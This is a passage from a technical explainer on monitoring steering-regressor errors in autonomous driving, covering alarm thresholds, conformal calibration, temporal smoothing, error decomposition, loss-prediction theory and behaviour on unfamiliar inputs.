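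The perfect predictor in this example has only two outputs, so no threshold can flag exactly 1 per cent of frames. Real predictors produce a range of values. If the average error on hard frames varied evenly between 3.5 and 4.5 degrees, and the predictor predicted that average perfectly, the 99th percentile of the predicted errors would be 4.4 degrees. An alarm set there would flag 1 per cent of frames but catch only about 9 per cent of failures. Failures occur on about 3.5 per cent of frames, so even a monitor that flagged only failures could catch at most 29 per cent of them while flagging 1 per cent of frames. The 99th percentile is a poor default if the regressor fails on more than 1 per cent of frames from known roads.

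Chen, Yoon and Shao, in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2020), applied the quantile rule to an error predictor. Their second network receives a saliency map and ten numbers from the last hidden layer of the steering regressor, and it learns to output the absolute steering error. They call an input novel if this output lies in the top 1 per cent of outputs on the training set, a figure they took from Richter and Roy. The distribution of outputs is the correct one to use, but the paper is easy to misread on this point. It uses n(x) for both the network's output and the true absolute error, and it describes the threshold as coming from "the error distribution obtained in the training phase". An engineer who took this to mean the true errors could set the threshold too high for the alarm ever to sound. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues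 found the threshold unnecessary because the scores of training images and novel images were far apart.

### Conformal calibration

The 99th percentile of a limited sample is only an estimate, and the true share of new frames above it may be larger than 1 per cent. Conformal calibration adjusts the choice so that the probability of flagging a new ordinary input is at most the target, even with a small sample. It needs n scores from drives held out from the training of both networks. For a target α, the alarm threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

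k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 scores and a 1 per cent target, 1,001 × 0.99 is 990.99, so the threshold is the 991st smallest score.

If the new input's score and the 1,000 recorded scores all arose in the same way, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when they are sorted together. It exceeds the 991st smallest recorded score only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under the 1 per cent target. Using the 990th smallest score would raise the probability to 11/1,001, just over the target. This proof doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but a 1 per cent target requires at least 99 recorded scores. With fewer, the probability that a new score exceeds even the largest recorded one is above 1 per cent.

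The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With any one set of 1,000 scores, the share of new frames flagged will typically differ from 1 per cent by about 0.3 percentage points.

The calibration data determines what the guarantee covers. If the scores come from all ordinary frames, the guarantee limits the share of ordinary frames that are flagged. The false alarm rate counts only harmless frames, so to limit it, the engineer must first remove from the calibration data the frames on which the true error reached the failure threshold.

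Calibrating on failures limits misses instead. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes such a monitor, which warns a pilot before an aircraft leaves safe conditions. Each version was calibrated with only 50 unsafe runs. Across ten versions, tested on 500 runs, the share of unsafe runs without a timely warning stayed below the chosen limit. For an error predictor with 50 recorded failures and a 10 per cent limit on misses, the alarm threshold would be the fifth-lowest score among those failures. A new failure would score below it, and so be missed, with a probability of 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. This method does not limit false alarms, however, and a weak monitor might have to flag most of the drive to meet the limit on misses.

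### Video frames and changed conditions

The counting argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 consecutive frames cover about 33 seconds, perhaps on a single stretch of sunny highway. They resemble one another far more than they resemble a frame from another day's drive, and they carry much less information than 1,000 independent frames.

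Taking one random frame from each of 1,000 separate drives would restore the guarantee for a random frame from a new drive of the same kind. But it would still allow every frame to be flagged in one drive out of 100 and none in the other 99. A driver cares more about whether the alarm will sound during a trip, so calibrating on whole drives is more useful. The alarm stays silent throughout a drive if the highest score stays below the threshold, so the engineer records the highest score in each drive and applies the conformal rule to those maxima. Limiting the chance of an alarm to 1 per cent per new drive of the same kind requires at least 99 recorded drives.

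*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates a robot's monitor on whole runs. The monitor decides whether a condition holds by measuring how far a numerical summary of the robot's current observation lies from a reference. For each calibration run, the method records the largest distance at any moment when the condition actually held, then applies the conformal rule to these values. If the calibration and test runs are exchangeable, the probability that the monitor recognises the condition at every moment it holds in a new run is at least the chosen level.

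In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) monitor robots that follow written instructions. A small network scores each step of a task, and the alarm threshold at each step equals the average score of successful calibration runs at that step plus a margin. The method guarantees a limit on the probability that a new successful run has any false alarm. Park and colleagues report results averaged over limits of 15, 20 and 25 per cent. Because these limits apply to whole runs, they are much stricter than a limit of 1 per cent of frames. A monitor that flags 1 per cent of the 54,000 frames in a half-hour drive flags about 540 frames, while a 20 per cent limit per drive means that at least four out of five successful drives have no alarm. Park and colleagues also found that stricter limits delayed the detection of real failures.

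Changed conditions break exchangeability even for whole drives. If all the calibration drives were in dry weather, a drive in snow comes from a different distribution, and the guaranteed false alarm rate no longer applies. In the simulations by Stocco and colleagues, thresholds set from ordinary driving produced more false alarms in rain, snow, fog or darkness. The table gives the rates for the variational autoencoder, measured on windows of about three seconds.

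| Target | Ordinary conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The extra alarms count as false only because no crash or road departure followed soon afterwards. The images were unfamiliar, so a novelty detector should respond to them. A different change in conditions might lower the scores instead, and the monitor would then flag less than the target share. Conformal calibration limits false alarms on familiar roads but does not guarantee that the monitor will catch anything unfamiliar.

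### How many alarms in an hour

A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent means 1,080 flagged frames an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds if they are evenly spaced. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile still flags 108 an hour. The engineer would need roughly the 99.999th percentile to get one flagged frame an hour. Conformal calibration at that level would take about 108,000 scores, or an hour of video, if the frames were exchangeable. Because neighbouring frames are so similar, it would take many hours.

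Flagged frames tend to come in clusters, because whatever makes one frame difficult is usually still visible in the next. If every difficult stretch lasts two seconds, it contains 60 frames, and the 1,080 flagged frames amount to 18 alarms an hour. Most drivers would still switch off a system that interrupted them about every three minutes without good reason. The number of separate alarms is more informative than the share of flagged frames, but counting alarms requires a rule for when one ends and the next begins. Stocco and colleagues assumed that the first alarm starts a recovery procedure, and they ignored further alarms while it was running.

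Raising the threshold reduces alarms but increases misses. In one experiment, when the target false-alarm rate was lowered from 5 to 1 per cent, the variational autoencoder caught 56 per cent of dangerous stretches, down from 77 per cent. At still lower targets, both false alarms and correct detections fell close to zero, and the researchers considered the monitor useless.

### Smoothing the scores over time

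Averaging recent scores removes isolated peaks, which seldom matter because a car hardly moves in a thirtieth of a second. Stocco and colleagues compared the alarm threshold with a moving average

s̄ₜ = (1/k) Σᵢ sₜ₋ᵢ, for i from 1 to k

where sₜ₋ᵢ is the score i frames ago. Suppose that k is 10, the predicted error is normally one degree, and the alarm threshold is four. A single frame with a predicted error of nine degrees raises the average to only 1.8, so no alarm sounds. If the predicted error stays at nine, the average passes four after four frames. The delay is about an eighth of a second, during which a car travelling at 100 km/h covers nearly four metres. Averaging over a full second of video would make the delay about three times as long.

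Smoothing changes the distribution of the scores, so the alarm threshold must be set from smoothed scores. Averages vary less than single scores and seldom reach the single scores' 99th percentile, so a threshold set from single scores would repeat the mistake of the 9.2-degree alarm in a milder form. Stocco and colleagues fitted their gamma distribution to unsmoothed errors but compared smoothed errors with the resulting threshold. This may partly explain why a 1 per cent target produced false alarms in only 0.2 per cent of ordinary windows. Their targets also apply to single frames, while their measured rates apply to windows of 30 frames, so the close match at 5 per cent is weaker evidence for the fitted curve than it seems.

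Park and colleagues smooth earlier, averaging the robot model's internal features over short windows before computing a score. Moderate windows worked better than very short ones, and the best length was four steps for one robot model and eight for another. Planners that output whole trajectories also allow a sequential test, which accumulates evidence from forecast errors as they become observable.

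### Thresholds that depend on speed or curvature

A single alarm threshold applies to all roads, although predicted errors are normally higher in bends. Suppose the easy frames in the earlier example show straight roads and the hard ones show bends. With the alarm at 4.4 degrees, every frame flagged on known roads shows a bend. A predicted error of three degrees on a straight road would be three times the usual value and might indicate something strange in the image, but it would not trigger the alarm.

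The engineer can instead divide the calibration data by curvature and take a separate 99th percentile for each group. The monitor then flags 1 per cent of straight frames and 1 per cent of frames in bends. This helps detect unusual inputs but makes the monitor worse at finding failures. In the example, the regressor fails on 29 per cent of frames in bends and on 0.7 per cent of straight frames. With separate percentiles, nine-tenths of the flagged frames are on straight roads, where failures are rare.

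Advani and colleagues found a similar contrast in VAD, the trajectory planner they tested. Its planned position three seconds ahead was more than a metre to the side of the human driver's path in 24.7 per cent of cases on nearly straight paths and 52.5 per cent on strongly curved ones. The best monitor's AUROC for these failures fell to about 0.70 on the strongly curved paths. Separate thresholds would change how many curved paths the monitor flags, but not how well it ranks them.

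Another reason to vary the threshold is that the same steering error takes a car out of its lane sooner at high speed. The alarm should therefore sound at a lower predicted error when the car is moving fast, even if the scores have the same distribution at all speeds. A percentile of the scores can't set this threshold because it doesn't account for the consequences of an error.

Each added condition also divides the calibration data. Five speed ranges and three levels of curvature give 15 thresholds, and a conformal 1 per cent target requires at least 99 exchangeable scores for each, or 1,485 in all. The conditions must be measurable while the car is moving. Curvature could come from a map or the regressor's own steering angle.

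### Thresholds chosen from labelled failures

If the recordings include enough known failures, the engineer can choose the alarm threshold by its results. A common criterion is Youden's J:

J = share of failures caught − false alarm rate

J is 0 for a monitor no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. In the ten-frame table at the start, an alarm at six degrees catches two of the three failures and gives one false alarm in the other seven frames, so J is 2/3 − 1/7 = 0.52. An alarm at 2.8 degrees catches all three failures but gives three false alarms, so J is 1 − 3/7 = 0.57. Youden's J is therefore higher at the lower threshold, despite the false alarm rate of 43 per cent.

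Advani and colleagues used this criterion for their novelty detectors and set the thresholds from training data alone. On LaneSegNet, the network that draws lane maps, their monitors flagged between 16 and 50 per cent of frames. That rate would be far too high for an alarm that asks a driver to take over. It may be reasonable for choosing which maps to check again, particularly because the network made errors often. After their best monitor had rejected the riskiest fifth of frames, about a third of the rest still counted as failures.

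Youden's J produces such low thresholds because it gives equal weight to the detection rate and the false alarm rate, even though harmless frames may vastly outnumber failures. Suppose that one frame in 1,000 is a failure, and that J is highest at a threshold where the monitor flags 80 per cent of failures and 20 per cent of harmless frames. In an hour, the monitor would correctly flag about 86 frames and wrongly flag about 21,600.

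Assigning costs to the two kinds of mistake avoids this problem. If p is the probability that the regressor is failing on the current frame, leaving the frame unflagged has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The alarm should therefore sound when

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound when the probability of failure exceeds 1 per cent. An error predictor trained on failure labels estimates this probability directly. If the predictor was trained on absolute errors instead, the engineer must use held-out drives to measure how often the steering model fails at each level of predicted error. Both methods rely on failures from the recorded roads, so the estimated probability may be wrong on an unfamiliar input.

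## Why a model's error can be predicted at all

An error predictor that receives the same image as the regressor can estimate the size of the regressor's error, because the size depends partly on how much human drivers differ from one another, and training the regressor does not change that. It can predict little about the direction of the error, since the regressor could have used any such information in the image to correct its steering.

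### Two parts of the expected squared error

The split that Lahlou and colleagues make between reducible and irreducible error follows from a few lines of algebra. As before, f is the regressor's angle for an image, and μ and σ² are the average and variance of drivers' angles. Let a be one driver's angle. (No image recurs exactly, so μ and σ² describe what many drivers would do if each of them met the same scene.) The true error is the sum of two differences:

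f − a = (f − μ) + (μ − a)

Squaring both sides gives

(f − a)² = (f − μ)² + 2(f − μ)(μ − a) + (μ − a)²

Now average over the drivers. The values of f and μ are the same for all of them, and μ − a averages zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of the last term is the variance. The result is

E[(f − a)²] = (f − μ)² + σ²

where E means the average over drivers.

Lahlou and colleagues trace the first term, the squared gap between the regressor and the average human angle, to two causes: the chosen type of network may be unable to represent μ, or the network may have had too little data or training to learn it. They add that methods based on disagreement between networks can miss this gap. If five steering networks all turn six degrees too little in tight bends, their disagreement is close to zero. An error predictor trained on recorded errors would still predict a large error there.

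The irreducible error, σ², does not contain f, so it stays the same whatever the regressor outputs.

An error predictor learns only the sum of the two terms. To separate them, an engineer would need several drivers' steering angles for the same scene. Suppose four drivers steer 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees and the regressor outputs 9. The regressor's average squared error is 21. The drivers' mean angle is 5, and their average squared deviation from it is also 5. This is too low as an estimate of σ² because the mean comes from the same four drivers, so the standard correction multiplies it by 4/3 to give 6.7. That leaves 14.3 for the regressor's own share. Sending several drivers along the same road would roughly provide this data, although the traffic and light would change between drives.

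Training the regressor to output a variance along with the steering angle does not reliably separate the terms either. According to *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019), if a network still makes substantial errors of its own on the training data when training ends, its variance output includes them.

### An intersection with no route command

At another junction, half the drivers steer 60 degrees left and half steer 60 degrees right, and the regressor receives only the camera image. With right as positive, the mean steering angle μ is 0 and the variance σ² is 3,600 square degrees. A well-trained regressor outputs the mean, so the squared gap between its output and μ is zero and all of the expected error is irreducible.

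The true error is either +60 or −60 degrees, so an error predictor that recognises the junction can predict the error's size exactly but not its sign. The table compares an output of zero with two other outputs.

| Regressor's output | Average signed error | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 60° | 3,600 |
| 20° right | 20° | 60° | 4,000 |
| 60° right | 60° | 60° | 7,200 |

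The average absolute error is 60 degrees for every output between the two human angles, because moving the output one degree closer to one group's angle moves it one degree further from the other's. An error predictor trained on absolute errors would therefore output 60 degrees at this junction even if the regressor made a good right turn. One trained on squared errors would predict a larger error for the good right turn than for driving straight on.

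Real networks don't always output the average. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, quote Pomerleau's observation that his network could output two widely different directions at a fork, which often made the steering oscillate. *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation* (2021) reports similar behaviour in a network trained to follow a route and then tested without one. It picked a direction at random, switched quickly between left and right as it entered the intersection, and completed a wide, unstable turn. This switching does not make the error harder to predict, because the absolute error still averages 60 degrees as long as the output stays between the two human angles.

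Codevilla and colleagues say that the mapping from image to steering command is no longer a function at an intersection, because several steering commands can be correct for the same image. They acknowledge that one could treat this variation as random, but object that doing so ignores its cause, the driver's intention. They therefore gave the network an instruction such as "turn right at the next intersection", both in training and on the road. In one design, the instruction was an extra input. They noted that a network can ignore an extra input, so in a second design the instruction selected one of several output branches, each trained only on frames with that instruction.

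At the invented junction, the command would separate the left turns from the right turns, so the average angle would be −60 degrees for one command and 60 for the other, with hardly any variance around either. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible given the inputs. No network could remove the 3,600 square degrees using the image alone, but adding the command removes nearly all of them. A high predicted error at a junction may mean the regressor lacks an input, in which case retraining it on more images of junctions would not help.

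### Why the sign should be hard to predict

Suppose only the second network receives the command, and the command is "right". The regressor still outputs zero, so its signed error is now −60 degrees every time. Subtracting −60 from zero gives 60, the correct angle, so the second network is now part of the steering rather than a monitor.

The same holds for any predictable signed error. Let b = f − μ be the average signed error on some kind of image, and b̂ the second network's estimate of it. If an engineer subtracts b̂ from the regressor's output, the expected squared error becomes

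(b − b̂)² + σ²

This helps whenever b̂ has the same sign as b and is less than twice as large. If b is 3 degrees, even a poor estimate of 1 degree reduces the first term from 9 to 4.

In *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation*, Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2019) trained ordinary networks on twelve datasets of numerical measurements, then fitted a second model to the signed errors and used its predictions to correct the networks' outputs. The second model, a Gaussian process, took the network's input and output and predicted the error along with a margin of uncertainty. The correction reduced the prediction error from 2.30 to 1.46 on a yacht dataset with 308 examples, and from 1.03 to 0.70 on another dataset with 768. A network can easily miss a regular pattern in datasets this small.

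A steering regressor trained on many hours of video has had more opportunity to find such patterns. If it steered three degrees too far left on every bridge, training with squared loss would have tended to correct that, provided the recordings contained enough bridges. A second network of similar ability should therefore be able to predict little of a well-trained regressor's signed error. If it can predict some, the engineer should first use those predictions to improve the steering.

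The size of the error can remain predictable for two reasons. First, σ² varies from scene to scene, and training does not change it. Second, there may be a gap whose direction the second network cannot work out. For example, on roads with worn lane markings, the regressor might be four degrees too far left on half the frames and four degrees too far right on the other half. If the second network cannot extract anything from the image that distinguishes the two halves, the signed error averages zero, but the squared gap is 16 on every frame. The second network can still predict the squared gap because worn markings are easy to recognise.

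An error predictor could reach a high AUROC even for a perfect regressor, one with f equal to μ everywhere. For example, if drivers' angles have a standard deviation of one degree on straight roads and 30 degrees at junctions, the predictor could do so by ranking junctions above straight roads. As a regressor improves, its error predictor increasingly measures how much drivers disagree.

### The loss a classifier expects

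For classification, a stricter version of the argument covers the size of the error as well as its direction. Gollakota and colleagues asked when a second model can predict a classifier's loss better than the classifier's own output can. Their theory concerns yes-or-no questions. An example is a network that estimates the probability p that the driver will turn left at the next junction. The label y is 1 if the driver turns left and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (y − p)².

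The classifier's output already implies an estimate of this loss. If drivers really turned left with probability p, the average loss would be

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For p = 0.8 this is 0.16. Gollakota and colleagues call this estimate the self-entropy predictor. It needs no training, and they use it as the baseline. A loss predictor's advantage is the baseline's mean squared error in predicting the loss minus its own.

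Whether a loss predictor can have an advantage depends on how well calibrated the classifier is. A classifier is calibrated if each output matches how often the answer is yes among the inputs that receive it. For example, the answer should be yes for 80 per cent of the inputs for which it outputs 0.8. This is a weak requirement because, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes, a predictor that always outputs the average of the labels meets it. If 30 per cent of drivers turn left overall, a network that outputs 0.3 at every junction is calibrated, but its output doesn't help predict which way a given driver will turn.

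Multicalibration is stricter than calibration because it requires the probabilities to be right within each of a large collection of subgroups as well as overall. Suppose the network gives a left turn a probability of 0.8 on 1,000 frames, half recorded by day and half at night. Drivers turned left on 95 per cent of the day frames and 65 per cent of the night frames. The overall share is 80 per cent, so the network is calibrated at this output, but it is not multicalibrated across day and night.

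| | Left turns | Classifier's output | Loss implied by the output | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Night | 65% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A loss predictor that receives only the classifier's output cannot beat the baseline here, because that output is always 0.8 and the baseline's prediction of 0.16 is the correct average loss. A predictor that also receives the image can distinguish day from night and output 0.07 or 0.25. Each value differs from 0.16 by 0.09, so the predictor's advantage is 0.09², or 0.0081. But the engineer could also use the difference between day and night to correct the classifier's output to 0.95 by day and 0.65 at night. That would reduce the average loss from 0.16 to 0.1375, and the baseline would then be right in both groups.

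Gollakota and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The key step is an identity. For squared loss, the difference between the actual loss and the loss implied by the output is

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The factor y − p is the classifier's signed error. A loss predictor can therefore beat the baseline only by using something that correlates with the signed error, and anything that correlates with the signed error can improve the classifier. The theorem states this as two inequalities:

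½A ≤ M ≤ √A′

Here A is the largest advantage achieved by any loss predictor in a chosen set. M is the multicalibration error, the largest absolute value of the average of (y − p)c over all tests c. Each test gives every input a weight between −1 and 1, calculated by subtracting the baseline from a loss predictor's output and multiplying the difference by 1 − 2p. A′ is the largest advantage in a slightly bigger set that also contains mixtures of the loss predictors with the baseline. An advantage of 0.01 therefore guarantees a multicalibration error of at least 0.005, and a multicalibration error of 0.1 guarantees that some loss predictor in the bigger set has an advantage of at least 0.01.

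A loss predictor's advantage reveals different calibration failures depending on what the predictor receives. If it receives only the classifier's output, an advantage means the classifier fails ordinary calibration, and if it also receives the input, the classifier fails multicalibration. Giving the predictor internal features or outside information extends the test to subgroups defined by those additions.

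Squared loss has a blind spot at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25 whatever the label is. If a classifier always outputs 0.5, the loss implied by its output is exactly right even if every driver turns left. The theorem gives such inputs no weight because the factor 1 − 2p is zero there. Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing with several loss functions that have different blind spots.

The theorem also applies to loss-predicting heads like Yoo and Kweon's. If such a head predicts a classifier's loss much better than the classifier's own output probabilities do, the classifier's predictions still have a fault to correct. Ideally, the head is almost redundant by the end of training, though it may have helped earlier by exposing faults for training to remove.

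The team's small experiments support the theory. They used two tables of customer records, one about credit defaults and one about bank marketing, and defined 13 and 15 subgroups by features such as occupation, education and gender. They trained six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss predictor, which received both the classifier's input and its output. They measured multicalibration error as the calibration error in the worst subgroup. All four kinds of loss predictor had a greater advantage when this error was larger. Naive Bayes classifiers, support vector machines and decision trees were poorly calibrated, and for them the advantage was greatest in the worst-calibrated subgroups. The advantage was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, even within subgroups. The experiments used no images or driving data.

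### Why the theorem doesn't carry over to steering

A plain steering regressor gives no estimate of its own error for an error predictor to beat. A classifier's probability of 0.8 implies an expected loss of 0.16, but a steering angle of zero degrees implies nothing about the expected error. The regressor outputs zero both on an empty straight road and at the invented junction, where the expected squared errors might be 1 and 3,600. An error predictor that distinguishes the two scenes adds information even if the regressor's angles can't be improved. It need not expose a correctable fault, as beating the baseline always does in the classification theorem, because the squared error doesn't show whether the angle was too far left or too far right.

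For steering, the theorem is only an analogy and guarantees nothing. It does suggest a useful check of whether the second network succeeds because of faults that the engineer could correct. Gollakota and colleagues note that some tasks, such as outlining objects in images, may come without a self-estimate.

Some steering models come closer to estimating their own error. Kishky and Eraqi (2024), in *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning*, treat steering as a choice between classes of angle, as Michelmore's team did. Their aim was to improve driving in unfamiliar environments, but the probabilities such a model assigns to angles also imply an expected error. At the junction, it could assign half the probability to −60 degrees and half to 60, which implies a squared error of 3,600 for a car that drives straight on. A regressor that outputs its own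 variance estimates its expected squared error directly. For models like these, an engineer can measure a second network's advantage over the model's own estimate, as Gollakota and colleagues do. For a plain regressor, the natural baseline is the average squared error on held-out drives. This is the same for every frame, so a second network can beat it just by recognising junctions.

### Ranking the errors

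For an alarm, ranking inputs correctly matters more than estimating the loss accurately. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) connect the two in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* A selective classifier answers only when its confidence score is high enough. If it is right on 80 per cent of all inputs, a perfect ranking would let it answer 80 per cent without a mistake, or 90 per cent with 89 per cent accuracy. Real classifiers do worse, partly because of ranking error, the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong inputs to answer.

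Recalibrating the scores without changing their order cannot reduce ranking error, because the classifier still accepts the same inputs. Rescaling an error predictor's output likewise leaves its AUROC unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a better ranking requires new information about the individual input, for example from the network's internal features or from several networks.

They claim that the ranking error is limited by how much a loss predictor could improve on the classifier's own confidence, so if no loss predictor can do much better, the ranking is already close to perfect. Their printed proof is doubtful because one step replaces the squared difference between label and prediction with the difference itself, and the two are not equal when the difference is −1. The claim therefore rests mainly on their experiments.

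In one set of experiments, researchers trained image classifiers on 80 per cent of the training data and used the rest to train a small network that predicted mistakes from the classifier's internal features. They then measured how this network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence in predicting mistakes changed during training. On a task with ten categories, the advantage barely changed for any method tested. On one with 100 categories, it grew substantially for ordinary classifiers but stayed near zero for ensembles of five networks. On a task with 196 models of car, it grew still more, and only the ensembles consistently limited this growth. A second network could therefore add more to a single classifier's confidence on harder tasks. However, the reported values are changes since the first pass through the data, so a value near zero does not prove that there was no advantage.

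*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports a compatible result for image classifiers that are wrong but confident. Many detectors measure how clearly an image's internal features belong to one class rather than another. Shin and Kim found that the classifier's confidence already contains this information, so combining the two scores brings no gain. They found the useful signal in what remained of the features after they removed the main directions of variation. They scored each image by how far this remainder was from those of known examples of the same class.

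### Where a second network has an advantage

A weak regressor is the simplest case because it makes regular mistakes that a stronger network can learn to recognise. This helps explain why Mohseni's team could train an error predictor on the mistakes of a deliberately weakened PilotNet. If the engineer can retrain the regressor, correcting these mistakes is better than predicting them. But the engineer may be unable to retrain it if it came from a supplier or has already passed its safety tests. Gollakota and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, in which one organisation trains a model and others use it for their own tasks.

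Extra sensors help even if the regressor has extracted everything it can from the image. Suppose frost is invisible to the camera, and the regressor is one degree from the average human angle on dry roads and seven degrees from it on frosty ones. If the two conditions are equally common and drivers agree closely, an error predictor that receives only the image can at best output the average squared error, (1 + 49)/2 = 25, whose square root is five degrees. With a thermometer, it could output one degree on dry roads and seven on frosty ones. Gollakota and colleagues give the medical example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere and can add its own doctors' observations, which the classifier never received. In both cases, the new information could also improve the main model's predictions if its users can change that model.

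Features from another pretrained model can help for a different reason. A general vision model has learned from far more varied pictures than a set of driving recordings contains, so it may have distinct features for roadworks or flooding that the regressor never developed, even though the regressor could in principle have computed them from the same image. The error predictor still has to learn from recorded errors which of these features matter, and it may or may not work well on scenes outside those recordings.

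Research on language models suggests that a model's errors can sometimes be predicted as well from another model's internal features as from its own. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares the two approaches for predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly. Models often fail on the same questions, which could make the other model's features look better than they are, so the study also examines questions on which the models disagree. In mathematical reasoning, the model's own features had no advantage even on those questions. If steering networks behave similarly, a monitor built on a general vision model could predict a steering regressor's errors about as well as one with access to the regressor's internal layers. However, the result comes from text, and no comparable test on a steering regressor appears to exist.

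## Whether predicted error rises on unfamiliar inputs

An error predictor learns from recorded drives, and its alarm threshold comes from recorded drives too. Engineers most need the alarm in conditions that the recordings lack. The argument that it will sound there has three premises:

1. The steering regressor makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.
2. The error predictor outputs larger values on those inputs.
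3. Those larger values exceed the alarm threshold.

If all three premises hold, a high predicted error is a sign of an unfamiliar input, and the car needs no separate novelty detector. Premise 1 is true on average but false for many individual inputs. Premise 2 is the weakest, because the error predictor was trained only on familiar inputs, and that training doesn't determine its output on unfamiliar ones. Premise 3 can fail even when the other two hold.

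### How much the errors grow

Some of the clearest measurements come from trajectory predictors, which forecast where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, trained one on 388,406 traffic sequences from Moscow, all without rain or snow. They tested it on 36,804 others, of which 9,939 came from bad weather or from other cities, such as Tel Aviv. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.03 metres in familiar conditions and 1.23 metres in changed ones.

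The rise can be much larger. Shao, Li and Wang (2023), in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, trained a trajectory predictor at one intersection and tested it both there and at another intersection, in Bulgaria. Based on their figures, the average error three seconds ahead appears to have risen from about 0.58 metres at the first intersection to about 1.37 metres at the second.

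Both results support premise 1, but only for averages. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network that sorts photographs into ten categories on progressively brightened photographs. Its accuracy fell from 94 per cent on the originals to 80, 55 and 38 per cent at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. There is no obvious point at which a brightened photograph becomes unfamiliar, and the network still classified most photographs correctly at a factor of 2.

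A small average rise is of little use for identifying unfamiliar scenes, even to a monitor with access to the true error. Suppose that Wiederer's errors follow exponential distributions with means of 1.03 and 1.23. A random scene from changed conditions then has a larger error than a random familiar one with probability

1.23 / (1.03 + 1.23) = 0.54

The true error would have this AUROC if used as a novelty score. An alarm set at the 99th percentile of errors on familiar scenes would flag only about 2 per cent of the scenes from changed conditions.

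### Outputs that training leaves open

Training an error predictor minimises its loss on the recorded frames. If two predictors give identical outputs on those frames but different outputs on snow, their training losses are the same, so the recordings provide no reason to prefer either one. A predictor's output on snow depends on the network's design, its starting weights and how it extends patterns from the recorded frames.

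Extending these patterns beyond the recordings can give a low predicted error where the true error is high. Suppose image brightness in the recordings runs from 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regressor's average error falls linearly from three degrees in the darkest frames to one degree in the brightest. An error predictor that continues this line outputs zero degrees at a brightness of 1. But at that brightness, glare may hide the lane markings completely, and the true error may be larger than anywhere in the recordings.

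A head on the regressor's internal features also cannot distinguish images that produce the same features. If a snowy road and a clear road do so, the head predicts the same error for both, whatever its weights. This can happen because the regressor's training preserves only what helps to reproduce the human angle. For example, two dark wheel ruts in snow might produce the same features as two lane markings. The regressor would then follow the ruts, even into the wrong lane, and the head would predict the low error it learned for a well-marked road. An error predictor with its own layers does not rely on the regressor's features, but its layers also learned from familiar frames.

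*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related fault in camera-based aircraft guidance systems. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even when the internal features the output normally relies on are absent. The paper proposes checking for those features and discarding the output if they are missing. That check would not help with the ruts, because they activate the expected features even though they are not what those features are meant to detect.

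Wiederer's team tested premise 2 fairly directly. They froze their trajectory predictor and trained a head on its features to estimate the forecast error. When used to detect changed conditions, the head's output had an AUROC of 0.523, barely above chance. The head may not be the only cause of the low score, since the true error itself might have reached an AUROC of only about 0.54.

Shao and colleagues tested whether an error predictor still ranks errors correctly in a new place. They sorted forecasts by predicted error, discarded the highest ones step by step, and tracked the average error of the rest. A score of 0 means this worked no better than discarding forecasts at random, and 1 means it worked as well as discarding them in order of true error. The error predictor scored 0.919 at the original intersection and 0.763 in Bulgaria. The score for an ensemble of five trajectory predictors,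 which measures how much their forecasts vary, fell by the same amount, from 0.893 to 0.737.

The error predictor therefore still separated easier forecasts from harder ones at the new intersection. But the score depends only on how the predictor ranks the forecasts. If the actual errors in Bulgaria doubled while the predicted errors stayed at their old level, the score could be just as high, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would miss many more failures.

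### A rise that stays below the threshold

If the alarm threshold is 4.4 degrees, as in the earlier example, snow could raise the predicted error on a straight road from one degree to three without triggering the alarm. In a bend, where the predicted error is already four degrees, a rise of half a degree would trigger it.

The threshold is high because familiar roads include difficult places such as junctions, where a regressor without a route command makes large errors. These errors raise the percentile used as the threshold for every other scene.

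### Four scenes

The table illustrates the argument with invented values for four scenes. The regressor was trained only on dry roads in daylight, and the alarm threshold is 4.4 degrees.

| Scene | Unfamiliar? | True error | Predicted error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-covered lane | Yes | 9° | 1.5° | No |
| Straight road at night | Yes | 1° | 1.5° | No |
| Familiar junction | No | 12° | 8° | Yes |
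| Adversarially altered sign | Hardly | 20° | 1° | No |

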